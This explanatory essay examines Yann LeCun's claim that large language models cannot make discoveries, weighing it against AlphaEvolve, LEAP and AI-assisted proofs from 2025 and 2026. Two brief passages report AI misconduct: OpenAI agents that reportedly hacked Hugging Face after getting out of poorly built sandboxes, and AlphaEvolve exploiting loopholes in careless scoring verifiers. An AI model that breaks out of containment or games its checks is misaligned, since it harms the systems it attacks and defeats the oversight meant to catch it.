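# Yann LeCun's 2025 claim that large language models cannot make scientific discoveries

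## What LeCun claimed in March 2025 and how he has defended it

In March 2025 the French computer scientist Yann LeCun said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot make scientific discoveries. He argued that they mostly retrieve what people have already written and do not invent. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He had won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's counterpart to the Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks that underpin current AI (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Over the next twenty months AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems, and LeCun continued to defend his claim.

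A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. A chain of thought is text that the model writes before its answer, which lets it use more computation on a problem. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further, largely by rewarding correct answers, to work through problems in a long chain of thought. A world model, which LeCun thinks AI needs and LLMs lack, is a system that predicts what the world will be like after a given action.

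### The podcast exchange

LeCun made the claim to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in the Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025). Kantrowitz opened with a question from another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had observed that generative AI has more or less memorised the whole corpus of human knowledge, yet has not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would put together two facts about what causes a symptom and see a possible cure, and he asked whether we shouldn't expect the same of AI.

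LeCun answered that AI could make scientific discoveries but LLMs could not. He said their training teaches them to "regurgitate", to produce answers that fit the statistics of the text they learned from. He called the results amazing and very useful, but said that LLMs "in their purest form" are "incapable of inventing new things".

Kantrowitz then read from an essay by Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face. Wolf had written that an "Einstein in a data center" would require a system that asks questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask, and that considers whether everyone is wrong even when the textbooks and experts all agree. Asked whether an LLM could be taught to do that, LeCun said, "Not in the current form". He said an AI that could do it would not be an LLM, though it might use one as a component to turn abstract thoughts into language. He compared this component to Broca's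 area, a small region of the human brain that handles speech.

LeCun made several claims, and some could be wrong even if others are right. He said that LLMs are really good at retrieval but not at finding new solutions to new problems. He also said they are "certainly not good at all at asking the right questions", which he considers the hardest part of research. He said a future system that does these things may include an LLM as a component but will not itself be an LLM. He sees research as a division of labour in which someone frames the question, someone turns it into equations, someone solves them, and someone else remembers a textbook from a hundred years ago that solved similar ones. He credits LLMs with the skill of the person who remembers the textbook.

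The scope of LeCun's claim depends on its qualifiers, and he did not define an LLM "in its purest form." The phrase most naturally means a network that only predicts the next token, with nothing added, which would cover few of the systems people now use for research. But when Kantrowitz asked whether a reasoning model might do better if instructed to question its directives, LeCun extended the claim to reasoning models.

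"Not in the current form" is a different kind of hedge because it ties the claim to a date. If LeCun meant only the models of March 2025, nothing a newer model did in 2026 can refute him. But he also told Kantrowitz that inventing new things takes skills and abilities "that you're not going to get from LLMs". That claim covers all LLMs and has no time limit, so a later LLM could prove it wrong.

### Why he thinks so

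LeCun's main technical argument is about search. In classical AI, he explained, reasoning means searching a space of possible solutions for one that works, which requires a way to tell whether a candidate solves the problem. He argued that LLMs have no such mechanism, so engineers have to build it on top. One way is to have the LLM produce a large number of answers and have a separate system pick the good one. LeCun likened this to writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random, with some regard for the grammar, and then checking which of the resulting programs runs. He thinks this is a poor way to write code or to reason.

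This objection is about efficiency, and it is weaker than the conclusion he draws from it, because an inefficient method can still find a new solution. "More or less at random" also understates the quality of a trained model's proposals, since training by reward is meant to make good proposals more common. Two months after the podcast, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which LLMs propose programs and an automatic test scores them. This is the arrangement LeCun disparaged, and it produced results, though it is a separate question whether the LLM deserves the credit for them.

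LeCun was a little more positive about chain of thought, in which a model is told to generate more tokens than it needs in the hope that it will devote more computation to the question. He said this works surprisingly well "to some extent", but is very limited and does not amount to real reasoning. Kantrowitz brought up a circulating screenshot in which the Chinese model DeepSeek produced a novel insight into the human condition. He thought it sounded drawn from *Sapiens* and a few other books, and LeCun agreed that a lot of it was regurgitation.

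These complaints rest on LeCun's view of how people think. He gave the example of imagining a cube floating in front of you and rotating it 90 degrees about a vertical axis. You can see, without using words, that it will look the same as before. In his view, people and animals reason by manipulating a mental model of a situation, in what he called an abstract continuous space, rather than by writing out one solution after another and then choosing.

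LeCun was building an alternative at Meta called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. As he described it on the Big Technology Podcast, the researchers take a video and mask a large chunk of it. They run the full and masked versions through neural networks that turn each into an abstract representation, then train another network to predict the full video's representation from the masked one's. Because the system doesn't have to reconstruct the picture, it can ignore details that nobody could predict. For example, a pen stood on its end will fall when released, but no one can say in which direction, so the representation can leave the direction out. If the system also takes an action as input, such as a movement of a robot arm, it can predict the state that follows. It can then search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, which LeCun is willing to call actual reasoning.

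So his preferred machine also searches, and his objection is specifically to searching through strings of text. That is a good objection for moving a robot arm, since text is a clumsy way to describe where everything is. It has much less force in mathematics, where the finished product is a string of symbols and a computer can check a fully formal proof line by line. LeCun's own account of why LLMs work supports this distinction. There are only about 100,000 possible tokens, so a model can give each of them a probability, but nobody knows how to do that usefully for every possible next frame of a video. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, he admits he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction works so well for text. He had by then spent years trying to make it work for video.

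His last reason is that the hard part is building a system that can solve new problems without being trained on them. Two years earlier, Kantrowitz had asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a sheet of paper in both hands and let go with the left, and it wrongly answered that the paper would float towards his left hand. By March 2025 it answered correctly. LeCun said that perhaps someone working for OpenAI had given it that exact question and the answer. He added that there are endlessly many such questions and no training set can cover them all.

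That suspicion is fair for a question that had featured on a popular podcast, but it can be raised about any success on a question whose answer somebody already knows. Ruling it out requires an open problem, one with no published answer, which is why the mathematics of 2026 matters so much to this dispute.

### The four-year-old and the internet

LeCun backs his case against text with a calculation that he has repeated for years. A typical large LLM, he told Kantrowitz, learns from about 30 trillion tokens, at roughly 3 bytes each:

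3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person reading 12 hours a day would need something like 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old, meanwhile, has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The totals are about the same. LeCun pointed out that 16,000 hours of video is not much, since people upload that amount to YouTube in half an hour. A nine-month-old baby has taken in perhaps a tenth as much as the four-year-old and already knows that objects fall and that they still exist when hidden. He concluded that training on text alone will not get us to human-level AI, because text is "just not a rich enough source of information".

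The arithmetic is fine. The conclusion needs more than arithmetic, since two equal byte counts cannot show that one source is richer than the other. LeCun has to add that the eyes supply things which text leaves out. For spilled water and falling pens that is plausible, and the nine-month-old is decent evidence for it. Raw bytes are a crude measure in any case, because one moment of a child's view looks much like the next. (People blind from birth also grow up to reason perfectly well without any of the visual stream. LeCun partly covers himself here by saying that touch would do in place of vision.)

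The calculation supports a claim about common sense and the physical world, but it is weak evidence about whether LLMs can make discoveries. A four-year-old has a sound grasp of gravity but can't do research mathematics. What separates the child from a mathematician comes later, much of it from reading. The calculation would count against LLMs as discoverers only if discovery always depended on physical common sense, and LeCun gave no argument that it does. That assumption is more believable for laboratory science than for number theory.

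### What he forecast

LeCun said that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI, and certainly not within two years (by March 2027). He called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's idea of a "country of geniuses in a data center" "complete BS". He said we might instead get a system trained on so much data that it could answer any question a reasonable person would ask. Using it would feel like having a PhD at your side, but LeCun thinks a PhD is someone who can invent solutions to new problems. He said this system would be a gigantic memory with good retrieval, "not a system that can invent solutions to new problems".

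He also expected the replacement to be slow. He thought architectures that work at scale and can solve new problems without specific training would not arrive within three years but might in three to five, between 2028 and 2030. Neither deadline has passed. The two-year forecast also concerns human-level AI, which he did not define, and it could come true even if LLMs regularly made discoveries. The remark about PhDs is much easier to test because he specified what the machine will be unable to do.

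Another remark from the same conversation has held up less well. LeCun said that everybody was talking about agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, but that nobody had any idea how to build them except by regurgitating plans from the training data. By the autumn of 2026 he was being asked about OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face that July without human direction. He told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Defending his earlier remark would take evidence that the agents were replaying plans from their training, but his explanation was about the sandboxes.

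### After Meta

In November 2025, after 12 years at Meta, LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a company he founded to build world models, and remains a professor at New York University. Brown University (2026) reported that AMI had raised more than $1 billion by the time he lectured there in April. He therefore has a large commercial stake in LLMs being the wrong approach, though he held that view long before he founded the company.

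Most of what he said in the first half of 2026 was about whether LLMs will lead to human-level AI. NYU (2026) summarised a January interview with *The New York Times* in which he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end". At Brown he said that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and he repeated the phrase "complete BS", which he had used with Kantrowitz. He came closer to the subject of scientific discovery at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, where he compared LLMs to the printing press. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* paraphrases him as saying that they are a means of spreading knowledge rather than generating it.

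In July 2026, LeCun made an exception for language, code and mathematics when describing what generative models cannot handle. The exception fits his theory, since all three consist of symbols from a finite list. According to Dina, he acknowledged at a Paris conference that month that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well. The exception is harder to reconcile with the March 2025 podcast, where he said that most of the systems "don't understand basic logic", on which mathematics and programming both rest. He was asked there about discovery in general and made no exception for mathematics.

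### "It's still true"

In September 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith said LeCun's claim already looked falsified. LeCun replied, "It's still true", and cited robots and self-driving cars.

Smith had a strong case. LeCun had said that LLMs do not find new solutions to new problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a statement about points in the plane that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Nobody had published an answer before, so the model had none to retrieve. Quanta Magazine reported that the model also used ideas from a distant field. This is very nearly what Patel had asked for, a connection between known things that people who knew them had not made. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which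 concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute includes it in a list of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offers a million dollars for solving each one.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof has been verified by the communities around Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. By LeCun's own definition of a PhD as someone who can invent solutions to new problems, these systems did what he said they could not do.

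LeCun's reply about robots and cars does not answer Smith's point. It concerns whether AI understands the physical world, and a machine that cannot drive may still prove theorems. He could have answered Smith by saying that the search around the model, rather than the model itself, found the proofs, or that the proofs recombine what was already in the literature. He could also have said, correctly, that people had posed all of these problems, so the proofs do not contradict his remark about asking the right questions. He had made a similar argument in October 2025, when he mocked OpenAI because "solutions" that its staff had announced were already in the published literature.

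The podcast supports a more charitable reading. Right after LeCun told Kantrowitz that the hard thing is solving new problems without training for them, he gave the example of learning to drive, which a person does in 20 or 30 hours. So by a "new problem" he may have meant any unfamiliar situation, of which an open question in mathematics is one rather special kind. By that standard the missing robots do count as evidence, but the claim that is "still true" is then that LLMs lack a general ability that people and animals have. He defends that claim in his reply, but not the one he made in March 2025 when asked about scientific discovery, which was that LLMs cannot invent new things.

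His closest known comment on the mathematics is a remark he made in Seoul on 12 October. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying *The Korea Herald* in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that predicting the next word works very well for tasks with predictable sequences, such as programming and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is far harder to predict. He mentioned robots and cars again, saying that no robot does a task without training for it and no car drives itself everywhere, while any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice.

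LeCun presumably uses "predictable" to mean that a model can put useful probabilities on the next symbol, as it can for text but not for video. Nobody could predict the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in the ordinary sense, or it would not have taken eighty years. But if useful probabilities on the next symbol are enough to get from a famous open problem to its solution, then next-token prediction can lead to discoveries in at least one science, and LeCun has conceded the point that Smith was pressing.

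LeCun does not seem to see it as a concession. On 30 November, ten days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported that he had used a simple calculation to support his argument that a system trained only on written data will never reach human-level intelligence. He may well be right, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not test that claim.

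## Does the language model or the search around it make the discovery?

LeCun could defend his claim by arguing that the search around the model deserves the credit. AlphaEvolve is a good test case because it found new mathematical constructions using a design he had called inefficient. Its developers and others have also removed or swapped its parts to see how the results change.

### How AlphaEvolve works

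AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by repeatedly editing them (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts the system may change. They also supply a verifier, a second program that runs each candidate program and scores it. If the task is to find the largest graph with some property, the verifier runs the candidate, checks that the graph it builds has the property, and returns the graph's size as the score.

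The rest is a loop built around a database of earlier programs and their scores. In each round the system draws one program as a parent and a few others as inspiration, then gives them all to an LLM and asks for an improvement. The LLM replies with a passage of the parent's code and the text that should replace it. The system makes the edit, runs the new program through the verifier and stores it with its score. Programs with high scores are more likely to become parents, but the database also preserves some variety so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

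The 2025 version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that made most of the proposals and a stronger one that occasionally made better proposals. Neither model changes during a run, so any progress on the problem accumulates in the database.

### Forty-eight multiplications

The best-known result is about multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

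Every method of this type has the same form. To multiply A by B with R multiplications, one computes R products

m₁, …, m_R, where each m = (a weighted sum of A's entries) × (a weighted sum of B's entries)

and then obtains each entry of the answer as a weighted sum of the m's. Finding a method means finding weights that give the right answer for every A and B. Each product needs 16 weights for A, 16 for B and 16 for the answer, so a method with 48 multiplications is a list of 48 × 48 = 2,304 numbers. Checking such a list is routine algebra, but finding one is very hard. Even for 3×3 matrices nobody knows the smallest possible R.

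The LLM in AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that searched for the 2,304 numbers, rather than writing down the numbers itself. Novikov and colleagues started from a standard numerical optimiser, a program that takes random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error. The verifier ran each new version from several random starting points and scored it by the smallest R it reached and how often it got there. It also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact. The path to the final version took 15 edits. Among other things, the LLM added random noise to help the optimiser explore, a penalty that pulled the weights towards whole and half numbers, and a step that replaced some values at random. The improved optimiser then found a method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers, the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years.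 (Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they do not extend to larger matrices by the block trick.) Applied repeatedly to large N×N matrices, the new method needs about N^2.792 multiplications, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), while Strassen's needs about N^2.807.

On LeCun's reading, the LLM made a modest contribution to this. Noise and penalties are standard tools in machine learning and surely appeared many times in the LLM's training data. The optimiser found the numbers, and the verifier determined which edits were kept.

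LeCun's critics can reply that the checking and the search were both possible without an LLM. Anyone could have checked a 48-multiplication method in 1969. Researchers had since attacked such problems with specialised optimisers, custom search programs and AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system that used a neural network but no LLM. AlphaTensor found a 47-multiplication method, but it works only in an arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1. It is fair to say that neither the LLM nor the verifier invented the 48-multiplication method, but AlphaEvolve's new element was the LLM, which supplied good edits.

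### The wider results

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Most of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one. The previous record was 592.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another program sped up a key calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The scheduling rule is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs only retrieve existing answers, because AlphaEvolve fitted it to Google's own workloads and it outperformed the rule Google's engineers were using.

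*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), by four mathematicians including the Fields medallist Terence Tao, reports a larger trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two for each. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels where the answer needs the right combination of standard ideas and is probably the wrong tool where a problem needs "genuinely new, deep insights".

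Others have since built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 DeepMind's system had also found better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, a classic subject in combinatorics, and designed quantum computer circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

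### Taking the parts away

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with one part missing at a time. In the "no evolution" version, the LLM received the same starting program every time instead of the best ones so far. Another version used only a small LLM. Both did clearly worse than the full system on matrix multiplication, and removing evolution also worsened results on the spheres problem. Both the search and the quality of the model therefore matter. However, the published curves average only three runs, and no version replaced the LLM with random edits, which would have most directly tested LeCun's comparison with generating instructions more or less at random.

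In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's forerunner, which also combined an LLM with a verifier and found new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics. FunSearch could evolve only a single function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of LLM samples, and did not benefit from larger LLMs. AlphaEvolve evolves programs of hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and does better with better LLMs. FunSearch was fairly close to what LeCun described, since it generated a huge number of guesses and filtered them. AlphaEvolve handles harder tasks with a thousandth as many guesses, so the LLM's guesses must contribute more to the result, although AlphaEvolve also gives its LLMs much richer prompts.

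Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong LLM with one that cost roughly a fifteenth as much per input token. On a fairly simple problem about inequalities, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but beat the published record for a few dollars. That supports LeCun's claim, since extra calls and a verifier made up for a weaker model. On a harder problem, the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions. Runs that mixed in cheap models sometimes beat runs with strong models alone, perhaps because the weaker ones added variety.

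Work from 2026 casts doubt on whether the evolutionary search helps. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared purpose-built evolutionary systems with simpler methods, one of which just asks the LLM to solve the problem from scratch many times. In every setting, at least one simple method did as well or better on the same budget. In October, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reported that independent attempts can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that the simple methods in *Simple Baselines* never equalled AlphaEvolve's own scores, but it then proposes another simple method that is competitive with those scores.

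If these results hold up, evolutionary search contributes less to AlphaEvolve's discoveries than the system's name suggests. The other main parts are an LLM that proposes solutions and a verifier that accepts or rejects them. The verifier is necessary, but it doesn't supply ideas about how to solve the problem.

### The people

People also deserve part of the credit, because someone has to choose the problem and write the verifier. If the verifier is careless, the system may exploit loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem, as Georgiev and colleagues saw with AlphaEvolve. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

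One of their experiments concerned Nikodym sets. Take a finite plane with q² points. A set of points in it is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set small. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points. Then the team told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large, was possible. It immediately made progress towards that figure and eventually reached it. The hint did not say how to do it, so the construction came from the system, but knowing what to aim for was worth a great deal. (Preparing a problem took the team a few hours on average. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring.)

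Sometimes a person checks the model's output. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT on a question about an optimisation method that Yurii Nesterov proposed in 1983. According to Quanta Magazine, ChatGPT kept giving wrong proofs that contained useful steps, and Ryu fed the correct parts back to it. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later. This fits LeCun's division between proposing and checking, but the checking took a professional mathematician, and Ryu credits ChatGPT with speeding up the discovery.

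LeCun could also defend his claim by pointing out that he allowed for systems that contain LLMs as components, as AlphaEvolve does. But he expected the LLM only to put into words thoughts that had formed elsewhere in the system, and no other part of AlphaEvolve forms thoughts. The database stores programs and the verifier scores them, so the ideas for changing a program must come from the LLM or from the person who wrote the prompt.

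### LEAP

The LEAP system separates the contributions of the model and the search more sharply, because it uses an ordinary Gemini model with no special training in formal proof. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 60 olympiad-style problems stated in the proof-checking language Lean. They report that it solved 70%, compared with under 10% for general LLMs. The lower figure fits single attempts, of which about 2% succeeded. With 128 attempts at each problem, the model alone solved about 12% of them. On the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, LEAP solved all 12 problems, while the model alone solved none in 128 attempts at each.

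LEAP first prompts the model for an informal argument, has it translate the argument into Lean, and returns any errors for it to correct. If that fails, the model proposes lemmas, which are smaller statements that would imply the theorem, and Lean checks that they do. The model then assesses whether the lemmas are easier than the original problem, and LEAP works on each one in the same way. It stores the lemmas so that other parts of the proof can use them.

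These results partly support LeCun, but they also support his critics. Mass sampling with a filter did badly, as he predicted, and the structure around the model made an enormous difference. However, when Kung and colleagues gave the model a correct informal proof and asked only for a translation, it still solved no more problems in 128 attempts, so the main obstacle was writing Lean rather than finding the mathematical idea.

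The same setup also did not help every model. On the easier half of the problems, Gemini scored 36.6% with one attempt and up to 20 rounds of correction, compared with 20.0% for 128 separate attempts. With the same change, a smaller model trained specially to write Lean proofs fell from 10.0% to 6.6%. When the team removed the step in which the LLM judges the lemmas, LEAP did not solve one hard Putnam problem in any of eight runs; with the step, it had solved the problem within two. Lean can verify that a step is valid but not that it is worth taking, and in LEAP the LLM also does much of the searching.

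### Search inside the chain of thought

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, reaching gold-medal standard. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and had no proof checker or other outside tool to test their attempts. A year earlier, Google's silver-medal result had depended on AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean and uses Lean to check them.

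A model can learn to do this through training. Developers give an LLM many problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with a known result or code with tests. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that it is more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. If testing a small case or rechecking a doubtful step leads to more correct answers, the model will do it more often, without anyone having to write out the right way to reason. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero, a model trained this way, had begun to stop and reconsider its earlier steps.

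A reasoning model can propose an approach, find the flaw in it and try another, all within one chain of thought. This search through possible solutions is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that LLMs have no mechanism for search. He could fairly object that Deep Think pursues several lines of argument in parallel, which is still a kind of search around the model, but no outside program told it which line was correct. He could also fairly object that a verifier was essential during training, but the model still deserves credit for what it produces afterward, just as a student gets credit for her exam answers even though a teacher has marked hundreds of her exercises.

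The olympiad is therefore evidence against LeCun on whether the language model or the search around it deserves the credit. It does not show that LLMs can make discoveries, because the problem setters already knew the answers.

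## Are the mathematical results new?

An open problem avoids this difficulty, but somebody has to check that it really is open. OpenAI's staff failed to do so in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who keeps an online list of more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, called the post "a dramatic misinterpretation", The Decoder reported. LeCun commented, "Hoisted by their own GPTards". When Bloom marks a problem as open, he means only that he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

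LeCun was right about this episode. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, more or less agreed afterwards. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, quotes Bubeck's explanation in *Erdosgate*. Bubeck wrote that he was excited about how AI helps researchers find and connect what is already known, not about AI discovering new results on its own. This help is useful, but it is what LeCun means by retrieval.

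### From old papers to new proofs

Two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, nearly repeated the mistake. On Christmas Day 2025 they posted an AI proof for Erdős problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. On 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The same month a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 of Bloom's open problems. It found forgotten solutions to nine, about twice as many as the four others it solved itself. In May another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars each.

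First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, offers a cleaner way to rule out retrieval because it uses research problems that mathematicians have solved privately but never published. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, describes the second round, which 30 mathematicians graded at Harvard in June. Between them, the four AI systems tested solved seven of the ten problems. One solution used a different strategy from the human one and impressed the referees, while other attempts failed.

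On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results from an unreleased version of its Astra model, each with a proof in Lean. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group. A group is sofic if any finite part of its multiplication table can be imitated arbitrarily closely by shuffling a finite set of objects, and nobody had known whether all groups were sofic. Another result was a lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers, which solved a problem that the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000.

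OpenAI followed this on 6 October with 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs. One of the Lean-checked results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had proved any fixed bound below 1.

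Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean code, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the code passed his checks the next day. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and six separate checking programs accepted the shorter version.

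Forgotten papers could explain the October 2025 results, but they do not explain these later ones. Such a paper can easily contain the answer to an obscure Erdős question, but is unlikely to contain the answer to one that a whole field has discussed for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), LessWrong user djbinder writes that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that the Riemann hypothesis was perhaps the best known of these.

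### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance proof of May 2026 is a useful example because mathematicians have had time to study it in detail. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues shorten the proof and then each give their own opinion of it.

The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid. If the coordinates are whole numbers, the square of the distance between two points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are such sums in several ways. For example, 65 is 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65. Shrink the grid by a factor of √65 and all those distances become 1. By choosing a better number than 65 for each size of grid, Erdős obtained about

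n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant.

The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that nobody could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs would be below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. The model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for one fixed ε. In the worked example by Alon and colleagues, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but The Decoder reports that Will Sawin of Princeton puts the gain at roughly one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles.

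The grid points can be written as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with the whole numbers of larger number systems called number fields, which extend the fractions with roots of polynomials. Each whole number in the fields it used corresponds to a point with f complex coordinates, where f grows with the field. The construction takes all such points in a bounded region of this high-dimensional space and keeps only one coordinate of each, which puts the points back in the plane.

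Two of the resulting points are a unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. In the fields used here, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding it to a point therefore moves the point by exactly 1 in each coordinate, and unless the point was close to the edge it stays in the region and forms a pair. Suppose there are at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs, with B larger than A. Then n points have at least

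n^(log B / log A) pairs,

and that exponent stays above 1 however large f becomes.

To make B large enough, the construction needs many numbers with absolute value 1. In the worked example, these come from the prime 101, which splits in each field into f pairs of conjugate prime factors. There are k + 1 ways to choose k factors from each pair, with repetition allowed, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations in total. These fall into so few classes that at least one class must contain a huge number of combinations. Any two combinations in the same class give a number α, and α divided by its complex conjugate has absolute value 1.

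None of this would work if the whole numbers became too sparse as the fields grew, which usually happens. But Golod and Shafarevich had shown that in some infinite towers of fields the sparseness stays bounded.

Most of the parts had already been published. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers with infinitely many primes that split in the right way, Lenstra had used similar towers for error-correcting codes, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had published a version of the argument about classes. Alon and colleagues call the two lemmas that join these parts to the geometry "the key novelty" and single out the step of letting the field grow without limit.

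Sawin explains why people had missed that step. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one larger field and take more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that a larger field would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had once looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the fields grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

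The mathematicians differ on how much credit the result deserves. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought and saw it go quickly through ideas from many areas, then work methodically once it reached the crucial one. He concluded that current models are capable of original, ingenious ideas. Bloom considered the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who wrote the commentary would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. She also complained that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. The complaint is fair, because the model had presumably been trained on much of that work.

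### Retrieved, recombined or invented

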